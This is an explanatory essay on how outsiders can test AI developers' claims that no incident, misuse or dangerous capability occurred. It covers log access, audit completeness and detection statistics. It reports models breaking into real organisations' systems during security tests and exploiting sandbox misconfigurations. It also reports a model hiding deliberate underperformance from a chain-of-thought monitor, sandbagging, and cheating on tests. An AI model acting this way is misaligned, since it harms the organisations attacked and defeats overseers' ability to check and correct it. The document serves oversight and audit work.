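# Who gets raw logs when an AI developer says nothing went wrong

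## Claims that nothing happened, and the records that could test them

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, regularly publish accounts of how their models behave and how people use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release long safety documents about their major models. OpenAI and Anthropic also report on people who misuse their products, and in the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed tests in which a model had broken into the computers of real organisations. A good deal of this material consists of claims of absence, which are statements that something did not happen or does not exist. Examples include statements that a model did not escape from its test environment or that it cannot yet do some dangerous thing.

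People outside an AI company can rarely check its claim that nothing went wrong, because the events took place on machines they do not control. They would need the raw log, the original machine record of what a system did, before anyone has selected, summarised or redacted it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list what only the companies hold: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal test results. They judge that this makes independent verification of safety claims "nearly impossible".

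### Three kinds of claim

A claim of no incident concerns what a model did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal tests, looking for cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the result as "we found no examples". That result covers only tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. It excludes the incidents disclosed in July, which happened in a contractor's environment where someone had left the internet connection open, so the models had no boundary to break. The search also found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

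A claim of no misuse concerns what people did with a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to selected organisations. A small group on a private Discord channel gained access the same day, apparently by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report. One member's access as a third-party contractor helped, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its systems. The group had been using the model regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, which covered effects on its own systems but not what the group did with the model.

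Misuse reports have a similar limit. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation mentioned in its latest report (Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*). The report covers only operations that Anthropic found, so disrupting all of them doesn't show how many it missed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) words its finding about an influence campaign against American data centres more carefully, saying that OpenAI "found no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

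A claim of no dangerous capability concerns what a model could do, whether or not it has ever done it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "Astra does not reach our High threshold" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading severe risks. In one of the tests behind this verdict, Astra had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. It scored 78.05%, which OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High. But the system card also describes test results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. The claim that Astra lacks the ability therefore goes further than the evidence, which is that certain tests did not draw it out.

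*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that exists but that testers miss. Developers can word their statements to allow for this possibility. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in cybersecurity, treating the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states more flatly that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

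### None occurred, none found, nobody looked

Any of these claims may rest on quite different states of knowledge. "None occurred" describes what happened, while "we found none" describes the result of a search. How much the second tells a reader depends on which records the search covered and on its detection rate, the share of real cases that a monitor or reviewer finds. Developers that did not look seldom say so in print, and usually say nothing on the subject.

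By its own account, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run only automated reviews, after the fact, on a sample of the records. It began a full review on 23 July 2026, and on the same day it stopped all its cybersecurity tests because of what it saw. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reported that the earliest incidents dated to April, so for about three months it could have said in good faith that it knew of no such incident, even though evidence of one already existed.

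The victims might not have raised the alarm either. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

A company that reports no incidents may also be withholding ones it knows about. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test run by Irregular, the security firm that had also hosted the tests behind Anthropic's July disclosure. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). During August, an outsider could not tell whether Google had no incidents, had not searched for any, or had not published what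 it knew. Irregular said early that month that there were no "current open issues" (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). That may well have been true, since the statement was about faults still open and the Gemini break-ins were in the past.

### The records

Six kinds of record bear on these claims. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; particular contracts differ.

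| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: the inputs, outputs and actions of one run or conversation | The software that runs the model | The developer, and sometimes the customer or tester who started the run | Effects outside the run; runs that nobody recorded |
| Chain of thought: the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts | The model | The developer; outsiders often get a summary | Reasoning that the model does not write out |
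| Tool and infrastructure logs: commands, network traffic, logins to servers | Tools, gateways and servers around the model | Whoever runs the machine: developer, contractor, cloud host or victim | The purpose of an action; traffic by an unlogged route |
| Monitor alerts | An automated classifier, then the staff who review its flags | The developer | Everything the monitor missed |
| Evaluation runs: the settings, scores and transcripts of a test | Whoever operates the test | The developer, the tester or both | Abilities that the test did not draw out |
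| Account records: sign-ups, logins, payments, bans | The developer's business systems | The developer | The real person behind an account |

Transcripts and infrastructure logs matter most for testing a claim that no incident occurred. Account records and alerts matter most for claims about misuse, and evaluation runs for claims about capabilities. Each type of record has weaknesses that the table doesn't fully describe.

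When a model doesn't hide its reasoning, the chain of thought is the most revealing of these records, because it can show why the model did something. But the model under investigation is also the one that writes it. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to deliberately answer badly in a quiz on dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, against nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and it hid nothing when OpenAI only told it about the monitor. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that could do so could also make a false claim of no dangerous capability look well supported. Outsiders may also have less to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that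 tests models, could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning. But it intends to use summaries of the reasoning to monitor its cybersecurity tests, and the interface that users get did not supply these consistently. Up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

A blocking filter raises no alerts while it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, and an empty alert log from those chats would be no evidence about their content. Even when an alert is raised, reviewers can wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

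Account records identify accounts, and linking an account to a person requires inference. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) attributes a group of banned accounts to users "likely" in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

### Completeness, integrity, retention and redaction

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructed a small teaching example of what can go wrong even when an outsider gets the logs. A firm uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to summarise documents and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but nobody could check that claim as worded. Zhao requires a claim to specify four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and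 who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The firm might then claim that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand.

The auditor receives the agent's log for March. The log has a digital signature, and each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an entry later would break the chain. The signature and the chain both verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing email must pass through, lists four.

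Integrity means that the supplied records have not changed since someone wrote them. The signature and fingerprints are evidence of this, but they are not conclusive here, because the firm could have rewritten the whole chain unless somebody outside it holds a copy of an earlier fingerprint. Completeness means that the log contains every relevant event and that the auditor received all of it. Checking the three entries could not have revealed the fourth email. The gateway's record revealed it because that record is independent, meaning that it covers the same events but comes from a writer the audited party does not control. In Zhao's case, a different team runs the gateway. When the audited party is a whole company, a system run by another team in that company may not be independent enough.

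Even the gateway log does not show who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

Retention is how long a record is kept before deletion. For another email in Zhao's case, the server that stores approvals lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, so nobody can establish whether a person approved that email. A deletion schedule would have the same effect. If the gateway had erased its entries after thirty days and the auditor had come in May, the auditor could not have found the mismatch between three and four. This is why investigators ask early for records to be preserved. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all potentially relevant documents about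 its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Redaction comes last, when the auditor writes up the result. Suppose the contract lets the firm redact non-public information from the auditor's published report. Readers lose little if the firm blacks out the text of the attachments, but if it blacks out the gateway's count, they lose the finding and learn only that the log passed verification.

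### Steps of access

The most limited form of access to a developer's evidence is a summary, such as a system card or a blog post, which gives readers the developer's interpretation of the records. A set of records picked by the developer gives them a little more. Anthropic published a transcript from its analysis of the 2026 incidents, so anyone can dispute its interpretation of that run. In the same analysis, Anthropic claims that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". That claim covers every incident, so a single transcript could refute it but not establish it.

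An outsider who can search all the records, rather than only those the developer selects, can choose what to look for and open runs that the developer considered uneventful. They still can't recover events that no log captured.

An outsider may also query the model. Charnock and colleagues classify this access by depth, background information and time. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including the option of training it further. Depth and information together define three levels: AL1 (black-box, minimal information), AL2 (grey-box, substantial information) and AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). Time can be the tightest limit. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another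 testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Querying a model cannot show outsiders what it did last month, but it lets them test what the model can do now and keep the new transcripts. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute, in its own tests in July 2026, documented 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

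Some facts are in no log, so an outsider has to interview staff to learn them. A person familiar with the Irregular tests told Sabin's outlet that the developers and the contractor had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how tests with internet access would run. A transcript would show that the model went online, but not that two companies had misunderstood each other.

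The last form of access is permission to publish. An outsider who may read everything but publish nothing can inform only the developer. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication. These forms of access do not come in a fixed order. A tester may have deep access to a model without ever seeing logs of its use, while a lawyer may have only the logs.

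People disagree about who should get which logs. Some think developers should keep the logs and publish what they find. Others would have evaluators read them under contract. Evaluators are outside bodies that test models or review a developer's evidence by agreement with the developer. Some would give public authorities the power to demand the logs, and others would also let injured people and independent researchers obtain them.

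## Why records can refute such a claim more easily than support it

One authentic log entry can disprove a claim that nothing went wrong, but even a very large number of clean entries may not be enough to prove it. The reasons are partly logical and partly statistical, and they apply equally to a developer, a contracted evaluator, a regulator and an injured person's lawyer.

### Three verdicts

Once a claim specifies the policy, scope, records and decision rule that Zhao requires, an auditor can read the logs and return one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

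The idea of settling a claim's terms in advance comes from accountancy, where practitioners ask before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at that stage. Veterinary epidemiologists work from a similar list when they assess whether a country's cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches…*, want four things settled beforehand: what counts as a case, which population, which period, and how rare an infection the search should be able to detect. AI developers seldom state the last of these.

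In Zhao's March email example, the firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand, and it names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A different team runs the authorization server that stores the grants. The auditor first looks at the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. On this evidence the verdict on the March claim is "undecidable", because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record the emails it sent.

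Three records show that an email from 4 March met the policy. The agent's log identifies a grant, the authorization server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and a matching fingerprint. But the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor still has to match every other delivery.

On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its chat interface had logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the authorization server has no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete for that period, the missing grant contradicts the claim, whatever the other records show. It shows only that nobody approved the email in the way the policy requires, and the user may still have meant to send it.

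Two other emails remain undecidable. The approval record for one may have disappeared in the storage migration, and reporting that email as a violation would be a mistake because the approval may well have existed. Only the gateway logged the other, the fourth email. If the agent had never sent the email of 6 March, these gaps would have left the claim undecidable rather than supported. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

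### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. In an alternative history, it also sent a third email, *c*, without a grant and left *c* out of its log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the agent's log is the same in both.

Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A rule that uses only the agent's log has the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This argument is the complete proof of what Zhao calls the same-records lemma.

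The lemma extends to any claim that a company backs only with records it writes itself. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If the claim is true, there is another possible history in which the agent committed one additional violation and did not record it. The company's records would look the same in both histories, so a sound rule never returns "supported" on those records alone, however many clean entries they contain.

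Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents one, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Under these assumptions, any action in the records must have happened. In the email case, the auditor also needs a complete log of the approvals granted, because the violation is a missing approval. A claim such as "no model broke out of its test environment" is easier to refute, because one authentic transcript of a breakout is enough.

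An incident in the logs refutes the claim "no incidents occurred", but not the claim "we found no incidents". To refute the second claim, an outsider would need records of the developer's search, such as a monitor alert that somebody saw and dismissed.

### What signatures leave open

Developers of logging tools often offer signatures and hash chains (the linked fingerprints from the email example) as an audit trail, but these don't reveal omitted events. If the agent leaves out email *c* before anyone signs the log, the signature on the shorter log is valid and every link in its chain is correct. Depositing a copy of the latest fingerprint with an outsider doesn't help either, because that fingerprint covers only the entries the company submitted. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the audited software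 flagged all 28.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's work extends, grades logs by their protection, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Even a signed log can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one recording system, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal" and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

Entries can also go missing by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain still verifies because only its most recent entries are missing.

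Shaw tested a system built to prevent this. It decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, and saves a record of each decision before answering. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with deliberately induced crashes, freezes and full disks, the log contained every decision the system returned. Shaw then weakened the database settings so that the system could answer before the record was safely on disk. This version lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still verified. Shaw could count the losses only because the program making the requests kept its own list, an independent record like Zhao's.

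The safer design is slower. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second on the laptop Shaw used. The design also deals with accidents, but not with a company that routes an action around the system. Even a complete log of decisions doesn't show which actions were carried out. In this case, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never received an answer, so an auditor who read "recorded" as "carried out" would be wrong about them.

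An accountant might fairly object that Zhao's standard is too strict. Financial auditors sign off on accounts without excluding every conceivable history, and Zhao's method deliberately leaves out sampling and materiality, the accountant's judgment of which errors are large enough to matter. An unrecorded violation may be possible but very unlikely, though anyone relying on that needs some idea of how unlikely it is.

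### No cases in n reviews

According to Meletis and colleagues, absolute proof that a population is free of an infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. Nobody can do that for a national herd, but people can work out how common the infection could be without their tests detecting it.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the standard rule in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If *n* independent observations contain no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule, for *n* above 30, for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

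If each run has a probability *p* of containing an incident, the probability that *n* runs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

This limit assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *s* of them, a run produces a finding with probability *p* × *s*, and the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). This adjustment is routine in animal health. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for showing that a disease is absent, and all of them allow for tests that miss cases.

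Suppose a developer reviews 60,000 randomly chosen transcripts with a monitor that catches half of all incidents, and finds nothing. The 95% upper limit on the incident rate is then 3/(60,000 × 0.5), or 1 in 10,000. If the model made ten million runs in that period, the clean review is consistent with up to 1,000 incidents. The true number may be zero, but the review is not enough to distinguish zero from several hundred.

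More sampling would not turn this into support for "no incidents". To lower the limit to one case in ten million at the same detection rate, the developer would need 60 million clean transcripts, six times as many as exist. Complete access to the logs would remove the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from *s*. If four incidents occurred, a monitor that catches half of all incidents would have about a 6% chance of missing them all, so a clean search of all ten million runs is still compatible with four incidents.

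A small sample can also miss incidents that a full search would find. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three incidents. If each had been confined to a single run, a perfect reviewer checking a random tenth of the runs would have missed all three about 73% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper limit on its true rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time.

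On Kaur's analysis, such tests still have some value. If the question is whether 1% or 0.5% of answers are harmful, a clean record on 520 prompts favours the lower rate quite strongly, because the higher rate should have produced about five harmful answers. A single harmful answer would also favour the lower rate, for the same reason, but by Kaur's measure it would be weaker evidence than a clean record. When the rate in question is below about 1 in 750, the single harmful answer becomes the stronger evidence. Clean records can therefore support a claim that a common harm is below some rate. They offer much less support for claims about rare and catastrophic harms, or for the claim that something never happened.

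A developer could publish the limit next to the clean result. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends this for every study with negative findings, and Kaur points out that it would take an AI laboratory no extra effort, since it already has the numbers.

### How far a clean search should lower suspicion

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a rate. People deciding whether to believe a company usually want to know instead how likely it is that an incident occurred, given that a search found none. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule from a starting probability (the prior) and the chance that the search would have found an incident if there had been one.

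Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the logs contain an incident. If the search has a detection rate of 0.8, the probability that there is an incident and the search misses it is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability that there is no incident is 0.90. Assuming that the search raises no false alarms, the chance of an incident after a clean result is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. At a detection rate of 0.3, it is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%, which is not much lower than the original 10%.

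| Detection rate *s* | Limit after 60,000 clean transcripts | Incidents still possible in ten million runs | A 10% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 16,000 | 625 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 6,000 | about 1,700 | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 9.1% |

The last column describes a search of all the relevant logs when they contain only one incident. If they contained five, a search with *s* = 0.3 would find at least one of them 83% of the time, provided that the misses are independent. They may not be, because a monitor that doesn't recognise one kind of behaviour will probably miss all five examples of it.

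The 10% is a judgment, and the parties to a dispute will not agree on it. A critic who starts at 50% ends at about 17% after a clean search with *s* = 0.8, and at about 41% with *s* = 0.3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such judgments openly, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no cases have been observed. If the company and its critic can agree on *s*, they can agree on how much a clean result should change their estimates, because it multiplies the odds of an incident by 1 − *s*, whatever the odds were to begin with.

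Polio surveillance in Nigeria is an example of the method applied to a claim that turned out to be false. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely the country's health system was to detect the virus in each district and month. They multiplied the probabilities of every step between an infection and a report. Only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis, and then a clinic has to report the case, staff have to collect usable samples and a laboratory has to find the virus. Wastewater testing provided a second way to detect the virus.

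Nigeria went 23 months without detecting wild poliovirus from July 2014. Nightingale and colleagues calculate that this justified an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus, but it reappeared in the state of Borno in July 2016. A cruder model, based on data up to March 2015, had given a similar probability, 84%, but it had also given a probability of more than 99% that any surviving virus would be detected by the end of 2015. Nightingale and colleagues' newer model gives a 98% probability that the country was free of the virus by August 2020, when officials certified the end of transmission.

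The same reasoning applies to AI logs. A search finds an incident only if the system logs it, the company retains the log, the searcher receives it, a monitor flags it and a reviewer takes the flag seriously. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search detects 59% of incidents. The monitor's detection rate alone will therefore overstate *s* for the whole search.

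### Where the formulas fail

Both calculations treat runs as independent, but incidents in AI tests tend to share a cause, such as a faulty test environment used for hundreds of runs. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in a group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. If the 60,000 transcripts came in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones, and the limit at *s* = 0.5 would rise from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900. Kaur cautions that using the corrected sample size in this way is only a first approximation.

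Published figures often lack what a reader would need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an early model, gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur notes that readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is the one users experience.

The formulas also assume that the reviewed runs are a random sample of the runs the claim covers. Anthropic's search for sandbox escapes, for instance, left out the contractor's environment where the July incidents occurred, so clean transcripts from its own sandboxes can't limit the rate there, however many there are. Safety tests have the same problem. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. But the real queries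 came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests resemble actual attacks.

Reviewers can learn more from a limited sample by choosing it carefully or by measuring more than whether a failure occurred. Meletis and colleagues describe risk-based sampling, which concentrates on the animals most likely to carry the infection. Reviewers of AI logs could similarly start with the runs in which a model had internet access. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which lets them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This is better than only recording that the behaviour never appeared, but it still requires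 test queries that resemble real ones.

An unknown *s* is the hardest of these problems because clean logs contain no information about it. The list of incidents is empty whether the monitor misses everything or the model does nothing wrong. Planting known cases among the records and counting how many the reviewer finds gives an estimate of *s*. But even if the reviewer finds all 20 of 20 planted cases, the same arithmetic as before shows only that the detection rate is at least 86%. The planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if a real case involves a model trying to hide what it did.

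The detection rate can also fall from one model to the next without anyone changing the monitor. In OpenAI's quiz test, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's spoiled answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. A clean result for Astra from that monitor would therefore be compatible with about nine times as many cases as a clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, raised this possibility after examining GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tests often and fairly openly. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

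### Applying this to "no dangerous capability"

The asymmetry is especially marked for claims about capability, where *s* is the probability that the tests would draw out the ability if the model had it. One verified demonstration shows that the model can do a task, while a failed attempt shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools and time it was given. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits the method of elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

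Weak elicitation can make a model score below a threshold it is able to exceed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, which reports a test of how much it could speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). This was more than double its result in the standard setup, which was therefore below the threshold. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 did not need the next level of safeguards for autonomy, but it described a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

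The rule for scoring attempts can matter as much as the method for eliciting a model's abilities. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Counting the model's cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270, and discarding those attempts gave 71, with a very wide margin of error. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities.

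A model may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports growing evidence that models already do this, and evidence that they can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, and researchers checked the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, that puts a limit of about 0.3% on the rate of sandbagging obvious enough for the grader to catch. For sandbagging that leaves no trace in the transcript, *s* may be close to zero, and there is no useful limit. Anthropic wrote that subtle cases "could easily go undetected".

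Testers can measure *s* by running their procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. How well a test separates capable from incapable models matters far more than its length. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success against 10% of incapable ones. If that campaign fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, enough to lower a 10% suspicion to about 1%. The campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Results from a positive control that cooperates reveal little about how the test would perform on a model that notices it and doesn't cooperate.

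Another check is to compare scores on dangerous tasks with scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills. thezvi considers this the best defence against sandbagging, because a model would have to underperform consistently across many related tests.

An outsider's terms of access also change *s*. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can test only the public version of a model may be measuring its safeguards, because refusals hide what the model could otherwise do. They also note that query limits may leave too few results for a statistically significant finding. Access to a version without refusals removes the first problem. Access to the chain of thought helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to, as long as the model writes down its reasons.

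## View one: developers keep the logs and publish what they find

On this view, the company that runs a model keeps the raw logs, searches them itself and tells the public what it found. Most of what people know about the incidents of summer 2026 came from these disclosures. Anthropic's record is a good test of the view because the company published several long accounts of its own failures between July and October, and readers can compare later accounts with earlier ones.

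### The case for self-reporting

Developers can run experiments on the model that produced a transcript, which someone with only the transcript can't do. When Anthropic assessed its incidents in September, it restarted its models from the middle of the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw, and counted how often they went on with the attack. It also paused the runs to question the models, and it used interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into readable words or scores. All of this takes access to the models, one of which was a research prototype that Anthropic had no plans to release.

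Developers can also act quickly. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review. It began notifying the affected organisations three days later and published three days after that. An outside investigator could hardly have negotiated access in that week.

Confidentiality is another reason for developers to keep the logs. The transcripts of these incidents name companies that a model broke into, and some contain the companies' passwords and their customers' data. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, names none of the organisations "to avoid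 exposing vulnerabilities in their systems, and at their request". Ordinary users have at least as good a claim to privacy, since they never agreed to take part in a security test.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep logs private. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. Logs of cybersecurity tests may also contain working attack methods that others could copy. These are reasons to handle logs carefully, but not all of them require withholding everything from outsiders. Anthropic, for example, published the transcript in which Claude built and uploaded malicious software.

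The best argument for this view is that developers have volunteered facts that hurt them. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the break-ins for some time, since the victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which nobody outside the company could have discovered. It tries hard to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

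The September assessment contains the more embarrassing admission that Anthropic released a version of Claude Mythos 5 trained without exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. Anthropic had also trained a version with the exercises, which did slightly better on alignment tests, but staff found it much less usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

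One company's disclosure can also prompt another's. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic in turn urged other laboratories to search their own records.

### What the companies keep

A developer can only search logs that still exist. In a footnote to the July report, Anthropic wrote of its own tests, "We generally store traces for benchmark evaluations" (a trace is the record of a test run). "Generally" allows for exceptions, but in August the company still had transcripts from January, which turned out to be very important.

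Companies promise to delete many of their customers' conversations. In late 2025, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, which businesses use to build on its models. Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise applied a 30-day retention period. Google's Gemini app deleted chats after 18 months unless the user chose another setting, though Google could keep for up to three years any chats that human reviewers had read. Companies often revise these terms, and a court can order them to keep records longer.

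If a 30-day retention limit had applied to test transcripts, Anthropic's own investigation would have missed the incidents from April, because its search began on 23 July and would have reached back only to 23 June. The same limit on customers' chats prevents any search for misuse in chats more than 30 days old.

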